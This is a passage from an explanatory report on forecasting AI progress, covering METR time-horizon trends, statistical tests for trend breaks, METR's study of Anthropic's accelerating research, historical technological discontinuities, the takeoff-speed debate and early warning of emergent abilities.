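That range mostly reflected uncertainty in estimating the past trend line. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a model above the line did not permanently raise the forecast, whereas in a random walk it would have. The range left out future changes in the trend and whether METR's tasks resembled real work. METR wrote that most of its uncertainty came from these two sources, though readers who saw only the dates could easily have missed this.

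The range now looks too late. METR's November 2026 estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, is two doublings short of 167 hours. Even at the original rate of one doubling every seven months, AI models would reach 167 hours around the beginning of 2028. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would reach it by mid-2027, more than a year before the range begins.

### Exponential or sigmoid?

Resampling the data can't reveal that the forecaster chose the wrong kind of curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR might have done so. They proposed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential, bends and levels off:

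h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

In this formula, h is a model's 50% time horizon, d is its release date and γ is the ceiling. The function σ runs from zero to one, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it bends. METR had also considered a sigmoid, but found that the bend lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and the bend fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

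Ge and colleagues' sigmoid fitted the data much better by their measure, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the sigmoid by minimising errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Measured in minutes, the errors for the newest models far outweigh the rest, because the early models had horizons of seconds or a few minutes. The comparison therefore favours a curve fitted to follow the newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative and do not claim to have ruled out exponential growth.

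They also offered a reason for a plateau. In their second model, a system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own sigmoid. The product can look exponential for years if a new technology starts improving as the previous one levels off, but growth stops when no new technology arrives. They estimated that basic ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. This model's forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattened.

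Both plateaus turned out too low. A sigmoid is at half its final height when its growth starts to slow, so the simple version's ceiling is twice its value in June 2025. GPT-5, released two months later, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the same tasks, which puts the ceiling below about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 scored above that, at 4 hours 49 minutes, though with large uncertainty.

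The two-part model lasted longer. METR's seven-month trend implied a horizon of about five hours in July 2026, and with reasoning at half its final strength, the model allowed little more than one further doubling. That suggests a ceiling of around ten hours. METR measured 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, though it used newer and longer tasks, so the comparison isn't exact. But even a 60% reduction, the largest METR considered when it examined errors in its older task lengths, would leave 16 hours.

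The original exponential was also too low, giving a horizon of about seven hours when extended to November 2026. It was closer than the simple sigmoid, but a forecaster choosing between the two in early 2026 would have overlooked the possibility that progress would speed up.

A sigmoid's ceiling is hard to estimate because the curve is almost identical to an exponential until shortly before it bends. Early data fit a low ceiling and a very high one about equally well. A forecaster can combine several curves in one fan by giving each a weight, such as 80% for an exponential and 20% for a sigmoid, and drawing outcomes from each in proportion. The band then extends down towards the plateau. The weights are a judgement, and the fan still leaves out any curve the forecaster didn't think of.

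### Scoring a fan

The simplest check on a fan chart is coverage, the share of outcomes that land inside a band. An 80% band should contain about 80% of them. Checking this takes many forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent forecasts has a 12% chance that six or fewer outcomes land inside the 80% bands. Forecasts of AI progress are also far from independent, because one unexpected jump can push every later outcome out of its band.

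Farmer and Lafond had the same problem with their overlapping hindcasts. They used their model to generate thousands of artificial cost datasets, made the same forecasts on each, and measured how far the errors differed from the predicted distribution by chance. The errors on the real data were within that range when the correlation parameter was 0.63, but well outside it when they assumed independent shocks.

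A finer check uses every band at once by finding the percentile of the forecast distribution where each outcome landed. This is called the probability integral transform. If the fans are well calibrated, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. Clustering at both ends means the fans were too narrow, and clustering at one end means the forecasts were biased. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* used this method to check its cost forecasts.

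Good coverage alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone could draw absurdly wide bands eight times out of ten and absurdly narrow ones the other two, and end up with 80% coverage. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to do that, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For a band from l to u that should miss with probability α, one such rule is the interval score:

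S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the band, or zero if it lands inside)

Lower scores are better. The score increases with the width of the band, but narrowing the band risks a larger penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% band, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance between the outcome and the nearest edge of the band adds ten points.

METR's range of dates, late 2028 to early 2031, shows how heavy that penalty can be. If a model first reached a one-month horizon in mid-2027, the range, which is about 2.2 years wide, would miss by 1.4 years and score about 16. A wider forecast of early 2027 to early 2032 would score 5. If the horizon instead reached one month in 2029, METR's narrower range would score better. One outcome can't settle which forecaster has the better method, so the scores are informative only when averaged over many forecasts.

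Forecasters often evaluate a complete fan with the continuous ranked probability score. It measures the gap between the forecast distribution and the outcome over all possible values, so it doesn't depend on which bands the chart shows.

### The assumption behind the bands

The biggest thing a fan chart leaves out is the possibility that the process that produced the data will change. The formula K²(τ + τ²/m) allows for error in estimating μ, but it holds only if μ itself stays the same.

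In the worked example, suppose the pace of progress doubles just after the forecast, from 3.75 to 7.5 points a quarter. The index then rises by 60 points in two years instead of 30. That is 3.75 standard deviations above the centre, and under the fan the chance of a rise that large is about 0.4%. A complete stall is equally far below the centre and, under the fan, just as unlikely.

Those odds are hard to believe, given that the trend steepened with reasoning models and that METR found the pace had roughly doubled at Anthropic. The historical forecast errors in Farmer and Lafond's data offer a partial correction, because some of the technologies they studied also went through breaks in trend. With the wider bands based on those errors, the chance of a 60-point rise increases to just over 1%. Forecasters can also add an explicit probability of future breaks to the fan, but they can't estimate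 that probability from a series too short to estimate its drift precisely.

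## How can one tell whether a trend has broken?

A forecaster who suspects a break has to decide which part of the record still applies. The three doubling times that METR calculated in January 2026 show how much depends on that decision. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, two more years at each rate give very different results:

| Models used | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon after two years |
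|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.7 | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 5.6 | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 8.2 | 1,600 hours |

Seventy hours is less than two working weeks, and 1,600 hours is about 40 working weeks. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a forecast of roughly 120 to 600 hours. The other two forecasts, 70 and 1,600 hours, both fall outside that range, so the choice of starting year matters more than the sampling error METR reports for any one starting year.

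So far, the most recent data have given the best forecast. Over the nine months from Opus 4.5's release in late November 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's in early September 2026, the three rates predict horizons of about 14, 24 and 49 hours. METR estimated Astra's horizon at about 40 hours, although on newer and longer tasks. But a forecaster in January had reason to doubt the fastest rate. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a sizable share of companies' compute. Companies can increase their compute for reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute only while that share is small.

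### Testing a known date

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. Suppose companies adopt a new training method in a particular month, and a forecaster wants to know whether the pace of progress changed then. The forecaster fits one straight line to all n observations and adds up the squared distances between the observations and the line, S_all. Then the forecaster fits separate lines to the data before and after the date, with squared errors S_before and S_after. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce:

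F = [(S_all − S_before − S_after) / k] / [(S_before + S_after) / (n − 2k)]

Here k is the number of coefficients in each line, two in this case (a level and a slope). The top of the fraction is the reduction in squared error per extra coefficient, and the bottom measures the remaining scatter. With 20 observations and no break, F exceeds 3.63 only 5% of the time. If one line leaves a squared error of 100 and two lines leave 60, F is 5.3, so the forecaster would reject a single unchanged line. A high F could come from a level shift, a slope change or both, and the forecaster has to compare the two lines to see which.

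The test assumes that the errors are independent, but in the random walk used for the fan chart they are correlated, because one unusually strong model raises all later values. Lines fitted separately before and after that model can then look very different even though the underlying rate never changed. Testing the changes from one period to the next is safer.

In the fan chart's example, the average gain was 3.75 points a quarter and the shocks had a standard deviation of 2 points. With eight quarters before a suspected break and four after it, the standard error of the difference between the two average rates is 2√(1/8 + 1/4), or 1.2 points. A test would usually detect a doubling of the pace, which would be a change of three standard errors. It would usually miss a 30% speed-up, which would be less than one. Even with unlimited later data, the standard error would be 0.7 points, because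 the estimate of the old rate rests on only eight changes. Finding no break in a short AI series is therefore weak evidence that the pace stayed the same.

### Searching for the date

Forecasters seldom know the date of a break in advance, so they tend to find where a chart seems to bend and test that date. Because random scatter makes almost any series appear to bend somewhere, applying Chow's threshold to a date chosen this way produces many false breaks.

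In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews showed how to correct for the search. The forecaster calculates F at every date except those near the ends of the series, then compares the largest value with a higher threshold. For a long series in which two coefficients may change, the 5% threshold is 3.00 for a date fixed in advance and 5.86 for the largest F in the middle 70% of the series. By a standard approximation, someone who searched that range but kept the threshold of 3.00 would wrongly find a break in about 40% of series that had none. These thresholds are for series without a trend. Trending series need different thresholds, but the search still raises them.

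Leaving out the ends of a series is a problem for AI forecasters, who care most about the latest data. In a three-year series, the final 15% covers more than five months. The latest data on time horizons are also the least reliable, because they lie above the 16-hour limit that METR set for its older tasks.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks in 1998. For each number of breaks, a computer finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error. The forecaster then tests whether adding another break improves the fit by more than chance would. An alternative is to choose the number of breaks with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises complexity:

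BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln n

S is the total squared error, p is the number of estimated quantities, and a lower BIC is better. A break adds three quantities: a date, a new level and a new slope. With 20 observations, the break must cut the total squared error by at least 36% to lower the BIC. METR's January series had only 11 models that set a record on release, so a search for several breaks in it would have very little data.

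### How much old data to keep

Even when a forecaster knows the date of a break, keeping some of the earlier data can reduce the total error in the estimated rate if the break was small. The earlier data pull the estimate towards the old rate, but they also make it less noisy. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann examined this trade-off in 2007.

In the example with eight quarters before a break and four after it, if the pace has doubled, the estimated rate has a typical error of 1.0 point a quarter using only the last four quarters and 2.6 using all 12. If the pace has instead risen by just one point a quarter, using all 12 gives an error of 0.88, which is smaller than the error from the last four alone. Using the last eight quarters, half of them from before the break, gives the smallest error, 0.87. The full record is better than the last four quarters whenever the change is less than about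 1.2 points a quarter, or a third of the old rate.

The forecaster doesn't know the size of the change. Pesaran and Timmermann suggested choosing the window that would have predicted recent observations best, or averaging the forecasts from several windows. Averaging METR's three growth rates gives a horizon of about 300 hours after two years. This avoids relying only on the worst of the three rates, but there is no particular reason to trust the average if a lasting break has made the older rates irrelevant.

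### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

For its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared how well different curves predicted results that it had left out when fitting them. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, its mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each:

| Curve | Form | Implied progress |
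|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a new pace, or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two segments, chosen by BIC | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
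| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite value at a finite date |

Here t is the number of years since the first observation. The time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, so the single line represents ordinary exponential growth in the horizon, and the exponential curve represents growth with a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

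Epoch AI fitted every curve to an early part of the data and predicted the rest, then added one observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first training window ended in June 2024. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each window. This expanding-window method resembles real forecasting, and a curve can't rank highly merely because it is flexible enough to fit past data closely.

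The choice of models could also affect the result, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set records, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two were daily series, one carrying the best score forward until the next record and one drawing a straight line between records. The straight-line version prevents a busier release schedule from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

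The reasoning split predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index combined, but on any single measure several of the accelerating curves did about as well. Epoch AI tested how easily the ranking changed by leaving out single observations, or a tenth of the daily data at a time. It describes this check as approximate, not a formal statistical test. The data therefore support an acceleration but can't show whether the pace changed once or keeps rising, which would lead to very different long-range forecasts.

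The split also doesn't identify a single cause, because around the time reasoning models appeared, companies were using more compute to answer each question and more reinforcement learning in training. Epoch AI made the comparison in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had done well. Testing on later data reduces the advantage of hindsight but doesn't remove it, because nobody in early 2024 would have known to divide the models this way.

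On WeirdML, a single line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break could easily go unnoticed. Still, the exception matters because the three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can easily train models because computers can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

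### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of date

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the size of the apparent break in trend depended heavily on when it was assumed to have happened. Anthropic measures its models with the AECI, its own version of the ECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, reports that the index grew 1.86 times as fast as before if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it came at Opus 4.6, the next major model.

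Suppose an index normally gains one point a month. Over four months, it gains two points in the first two, as usual, and eight in the last two. If the forecaster places the break at the start of the four months, the new pace is 2.5 points a month and the forecast gain for the next year is 30 points. If the forecaster places it in the middle, the new pace is 4 points a month and the forecast is 48. If the index made a one-off jump of six points with no lasting change of pace, the forecast is 12. Four months of data aren't enough to tell which is right.

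The higher estimate rests on only about two months of progress, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures converted the jump in ECI over those months into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would have taken it from about 12 hours to 87. That looks too high, because METR later estimated about 40 hours for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

Later results from Anthropic also support the lower figure. METR estimated that the AECI grew at 1.9 times its old rate in the year from October 2025. If the index had grown at 4.28 times the old rate since Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, its average growth for the year would have been about 3.2 times the old rate, even with no acceleration before February. That is above the top of METR's 95% interval.

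### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's investigation gave outsiders their best evidence so far of a break at a single company. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two or three full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team conducted about 15 interviews and examined data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and test scores. Zvi reports that METR also saw estimates of how efficiently Anthropic turned compute into capability. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

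METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capability work, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

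METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on it. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

In a text reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains why a large acceleration was unexpected. Research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so a marked speed-up would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. Team members still disagreed after seeing the evidence, but most accepted that the pace had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

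Estimates of the speed-up differ according to the data and the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to earlier progress |
|---|---|
| METR's judgment from all the evidence | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

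The 95% interval is narrower than the range METR got by changing its method. As with the time horizons, an interval around one estimate leaves out the uncertainty that comes from choices in the analysis. METR's judgment also takes into account broader doubts, including whether benchmark scores reflect useful ability.

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the comparison may understate Anthropic's acceleration.

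The mix of tests matters too. Todd suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding and "agentic" tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while difficult mathematics counts for more in Epoch AI's index. METR warned that the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and that Anthropic's models were close to the maximum score on a growing number of its benchmarks. But METR also noted that the index had sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness and that some growth rates had recently increased again.

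### How unreleased models changed the estimate

Forecasters can distinguish a one-off jump from a steeper trend only by looking at models that come well after the suspected break, and for Mythos, most of those models were still internal to Anthropic.

METR had scores for three of the newer internal models. The Indian Express reports that these models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's technical report on that model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Including the internal models raised METR's estimate to 1.9 times and made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump.

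Unreleased models also create a dating problem, because a company may finish training a model months before releasing it. A chart that dated older models by release and the newest by the end of training would bend upwards even if progress were steady. If scores rise 15 points a year, dating a model three months earlier makes it appear almost four points above the trend. Anyone repeating the analysis would need to date every model the same way.

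In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Rodriguez reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run and that such runs usually bring a one-time gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord finds that the trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before. This matches METR's figure for all developers only by coincidence, since the two calculations correct for different things.

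Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were just the part Anthropic left in the public report. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked part of the analysis with public data, expecting to weaken METR's finding, and says he ended up convinced by it. Ord's objection is still a good reason for outsiders to keep a wide range, because they can't see the evidence that might answer it. But even Ord's estimate implies that progress has sped up.

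### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A break test can estimate when a series changed and by how much, but not why. METR's estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration is therefore a separate judgment, which METR considers very uncertain. If the pace doubled and the causes have additive effects, other factors would have raised it by about 20% of the old rate.

Rodriguez reports METR's argument that causes other than AI and training compute, such as a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, because the acceleration began around the time that Claude became able to write code for hours without help. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed much of the speed-up in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later.

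In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little effort and a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Staff also told METR that AI helped mostly by assisting researchers and made few major contributions entirely on its own. Estimating how such help might affect future growth requires further assumptions about research.

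### A policy threshold inside the margin of error

The exact size of the break matters to Anthropic because one of its safety commitments depends on it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses the commitment's threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

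Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. It called a factor above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR said publicly that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

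The test scores give a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so they can't show whether the true figure is above or below two. In the filing for its stock market listing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as quoted by Cotra. Rodriguez reads the filing as an admission that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. On 5 November, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in a statement published by ETV Bharat that Anthropic would release its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy.

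## How likely is a sudden jump, and how is it put into a forecast?

A break test can detect only changes that have already happened. To allow for future changes, a forecaster needs some idea of how often progress jumps and by how much. AI's history is too short to settle this, so researchers have looked at the history of other technologies.

### Jumps in other technologies

The best-known count of sudden jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. It examined 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and looked for single steps worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

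They didn't choose the trends at random. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that they gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. The suggestions came from social media, a bounty on the group's website and image searches for abrupt graphs, among other places. The researchers then looked for data on related trends and calculated the size of each jump:

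jump in years = (new value − previous value) / earlier yearly rate − years since the previous value

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives a simple example of a sudden jump. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. For decades, the record for that temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. Then a new ceramic raised it from 35 kelvin in 1986 to 93 in 1987. That 58-kelvin rise would have taken 141 years at the old rate but took only one, so it counts as a jump of 140 years.

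The temperature then kept rising at 5.7 kelvin a year. At that rate, a 58-kelvin rise would be only ten years of progress, just short of the group's threshold after subtracting one year. The choice of curve matters as much as the choice of rate. The SS Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

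AI Impacts found 88 jumps of ten years or more, including 39 of at least a century. Many came from sparse or noisy records in which almost any new value would have looked surprising, so a researcher judged which ones clearly departed from an established trend. Ten events caused jumps of at least a century that passed this test, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one such jump.

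The researchers went looking for jumps, so they treat 32% as a loose upper limit for technology in general. The average trend had about one clear jump of a century's progress every thousand years, but *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

The investigation included only two AI trends, and neither contained a ten-year jump. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the program that transformed image recognition in 2012, was a few years ahead of its trend, but the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

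A ten-year jump is also a very demanding standard for a technology that improves as fast as AI. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would be 17 doublings at once, an increase of more than 100,000-fold. Claude Mythos Preview was perhaps half a year ahead of its trend. A jump of one or two years would make most three-year forecasts badly wrong, but AI Impacts' count would not include it.

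Grace's more useful observation here is that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the link is real, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards. Grace says the observation was quick and needs checking, and the method probably exaggerates the link. When growth speeds up sharply, the next record can count as a large jump only because the researchers compare it with the old, slower rate.

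### How gradual progress can produce a jump

Some of the jumps came from steady improvements that passed a threshold. Planes became faster year by year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' first plane, given enough range, would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. The first plane that did have enough range was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, which put it 351 years ahead.

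A forecaster could have seen the jump coming by following the speed and range of planes separately, but not by following only the record for crossing the Atlantic. Grace makes the same argument about the first intercontinental missile in 1957. A missile has to fly extremely fast to cover that distance at all, and rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, so a jump was due once rockets could cross the ocean.

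### Many competitors or one missing ingredient

People have long disagreed about whether AI itself will advance in a sudden jump. Paul Christiano set out the gradual view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, building on arguments by the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He argued mainly that a slightly less capable AI would come before an extremely capable one and would already have transformed the economy.

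Competition makes the slightly worse AI likely. When many developers search for improvements to a valuable product, they soon find the easy ones. The remaining improvements take a lot of work, and each adds little. A sudden jump would require everyone to have overlooked an improvement that was valuable and within reach.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, replied in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He accepted that every breakthrough has forerunners but argued that they can be much less useful. In his view, an AI built on 19 of 20 crucial insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. He gave the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which broke the trend in computer Go although most of its techniques already existed. He also compared humans with chimpanzees, which have most of our brain machinery but far less than a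 tenth of our effect on the world.

Christiano answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the skills that made humans powerful, so those skills could appear suddenly as a side effect. Developers, by contrast, build AI to be useful, so he expected its usefulness to improve steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He thought human evolution showed that a small design change can bring a very wide range of new abilities, and that nothing guarantees AI research will avoid such a change.

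AI Impacts' data give Christiano's view some support. Trends in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while trends in measures close to that purpose averaged 0.3. But the second group had only six trends.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds none of the arguments for a sudden jump convincing, although it calls the question open. One of these arguments is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm that nobody has found yet. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused large jumps.

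In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that there is a missing ingredient. He describes a scenario in which a small team with little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within weeks or months. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely have breakthroughs that someone could have made many years earlier, but he gives counterexamples, including wheels on suitcases.

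Part of that scenario relies on AI improving itself, which is a separate issue. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that progress can be very fast and still be continuous.

The record up to late 2026 fits the gradual view well. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were two ECI points apart, which is less than two months of progress at the recent rate, so neither company had a large lead with its public models. Yudkowsky also expected the visible trends to continue until someone found the missing piece, so this is limited evidence against his view. Competition among existing methods can't show whether a much better one remains undiscovered. Competition may also do little to smooth progress when only a few companies can afford to build leading models.

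### Do abilities emerge abruptly?

A smaller version of this dispute concerns individual skills. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. In tests such as three-digit addition, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply.

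Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring often created the jump. Suppose an answer has ten parts and a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
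| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a task has many parts and the scoring gives no partial credit, a model that improves steadily from 50% to 80% on each part seems to have learned almost nothing, while a further rise to 99% looks like a breakthrough. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most claimed cases of emergence in a large collection of tests came from scoring rules of this kind. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how close each was to the correct one, the improvement looked much smoother.

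Their explanation accounts for many abrupt jumps in scores, but the jumps can still matter. If one error stops a program from running, its user cares about the all-or-nothing score. As with transatlantic flight, a forecaster gets more warning from tracking the parts than from tracking the final result.

Coarse scoring also can't explain every apparent jump. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) examined induction, a model's ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed the last time that sequence appeared. In Pythia, a family of public models, the paper's measure of copying rose from 0.02 to 9.7 on a logarithmic scale between one saved version and the next. The measure is continuous, with no pass mark, so coarse scoring did not create the rise. The rise may still have been less sudden than it looks, because the later version had trained on about twice as much text.

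### Forecasting an ability during training

Howe mainly wanted to know whether someone watching a model during training could tell when such an ability would appear. He used an early sign that researchers had already identified. Before a model learns induction, part of it learns to attend to the previous token, the word or word fragment just before the current one.

He trained 30 very small language models with identical settings but different random starting points. They acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The early sign appeared a median of 975 steps beforehand, and the models showed it in almost exactly the order in which they acquired induction. Overall training error gave the same order but only 50 steps of warning, so it was more a way to detect the change than to predict it.

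To test the warning sign for false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The sign gave no false alarms in these models. He then designed an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction, and the sign gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not learn induction. Combining the sign with an early trace of copying behaviour removed the false alarms.

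The 975-step gap changed with the training speed, so Howe replaced it with a proportion. Across 80 training runs, induction appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the warning. After a warning at step 5,000, for example, the rule predicts induction at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. He set the range before testing it on five new models, and induction appeared within it in all five.

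These models had two layers and ran on a single consumer graphics card. Howe also checked the order of events in public models, the largest of which had about one billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the leading systems. He studied one ability with a known early sign, but most abilities that worry safety researchers have no known early sign. A leading developer also can't train dozens of copies of its largest model, or versions that lack the ability, to check for false alarms.

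Even if the rule held for the largest models, it would give warning only in roughly the last sixth of the time before an ability appears. For an ability that appeared 90 days into a training run, the warning would come about two weeks ahead. That could help a company decide whether to pause the run, but it would not help with a three-year forecast.

Other methods predict further ahead by comparing models of different sizes. In 2024, Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Ruiqi Zhong gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models could do the task without that training. In their best cases, the predictions worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute. If companies doubled their training compute every six months, that would give a year's notice.

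### A yearly chance of a break

Since nobody can date the next break years in advance, a long forecast has to give it a probability. The simplest way is to assume the same chance p every year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one break in T years is

1 − (1 − p)^T

At 10% a year, this comes to 27% over three years. The forecaster also has to decide what a break would do. Suppose an index gains 15 points a year, with a 10% chance at the start of each year that the pace doubles permanently:

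| When the pace doubles | Probability | Three-year gain |
|---|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | 10% | 90 |
| Start of year 2 | 9% | 75 |
| Start of year 3 | 8% | 60 |
| Not within three years | 73% | 45 |

The average gain is 53 points, compared with 45 if no break were possible. If each break instead brought a single jump of 15 points without changing the pace, the average would be 49.5. A permanent change of pace has a larger effect the earlier it happens, while a one-off jump adds the same amount whenever it happens.

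### A mixture of growth regimes

A forecaster who doesn't know which growth rate will apply can give each candidate a weight. Suppose progress over the next three years will be slow, with a gain of 5 points a year, or continue at 15, or speed up to 30. The probabilities are 20%, 60% and 20%, so the three-year gains are 15, 45 and 90 points:

mean = 0.2 × 15 + 0.6 × 45 + 0.2 × 90 = 48

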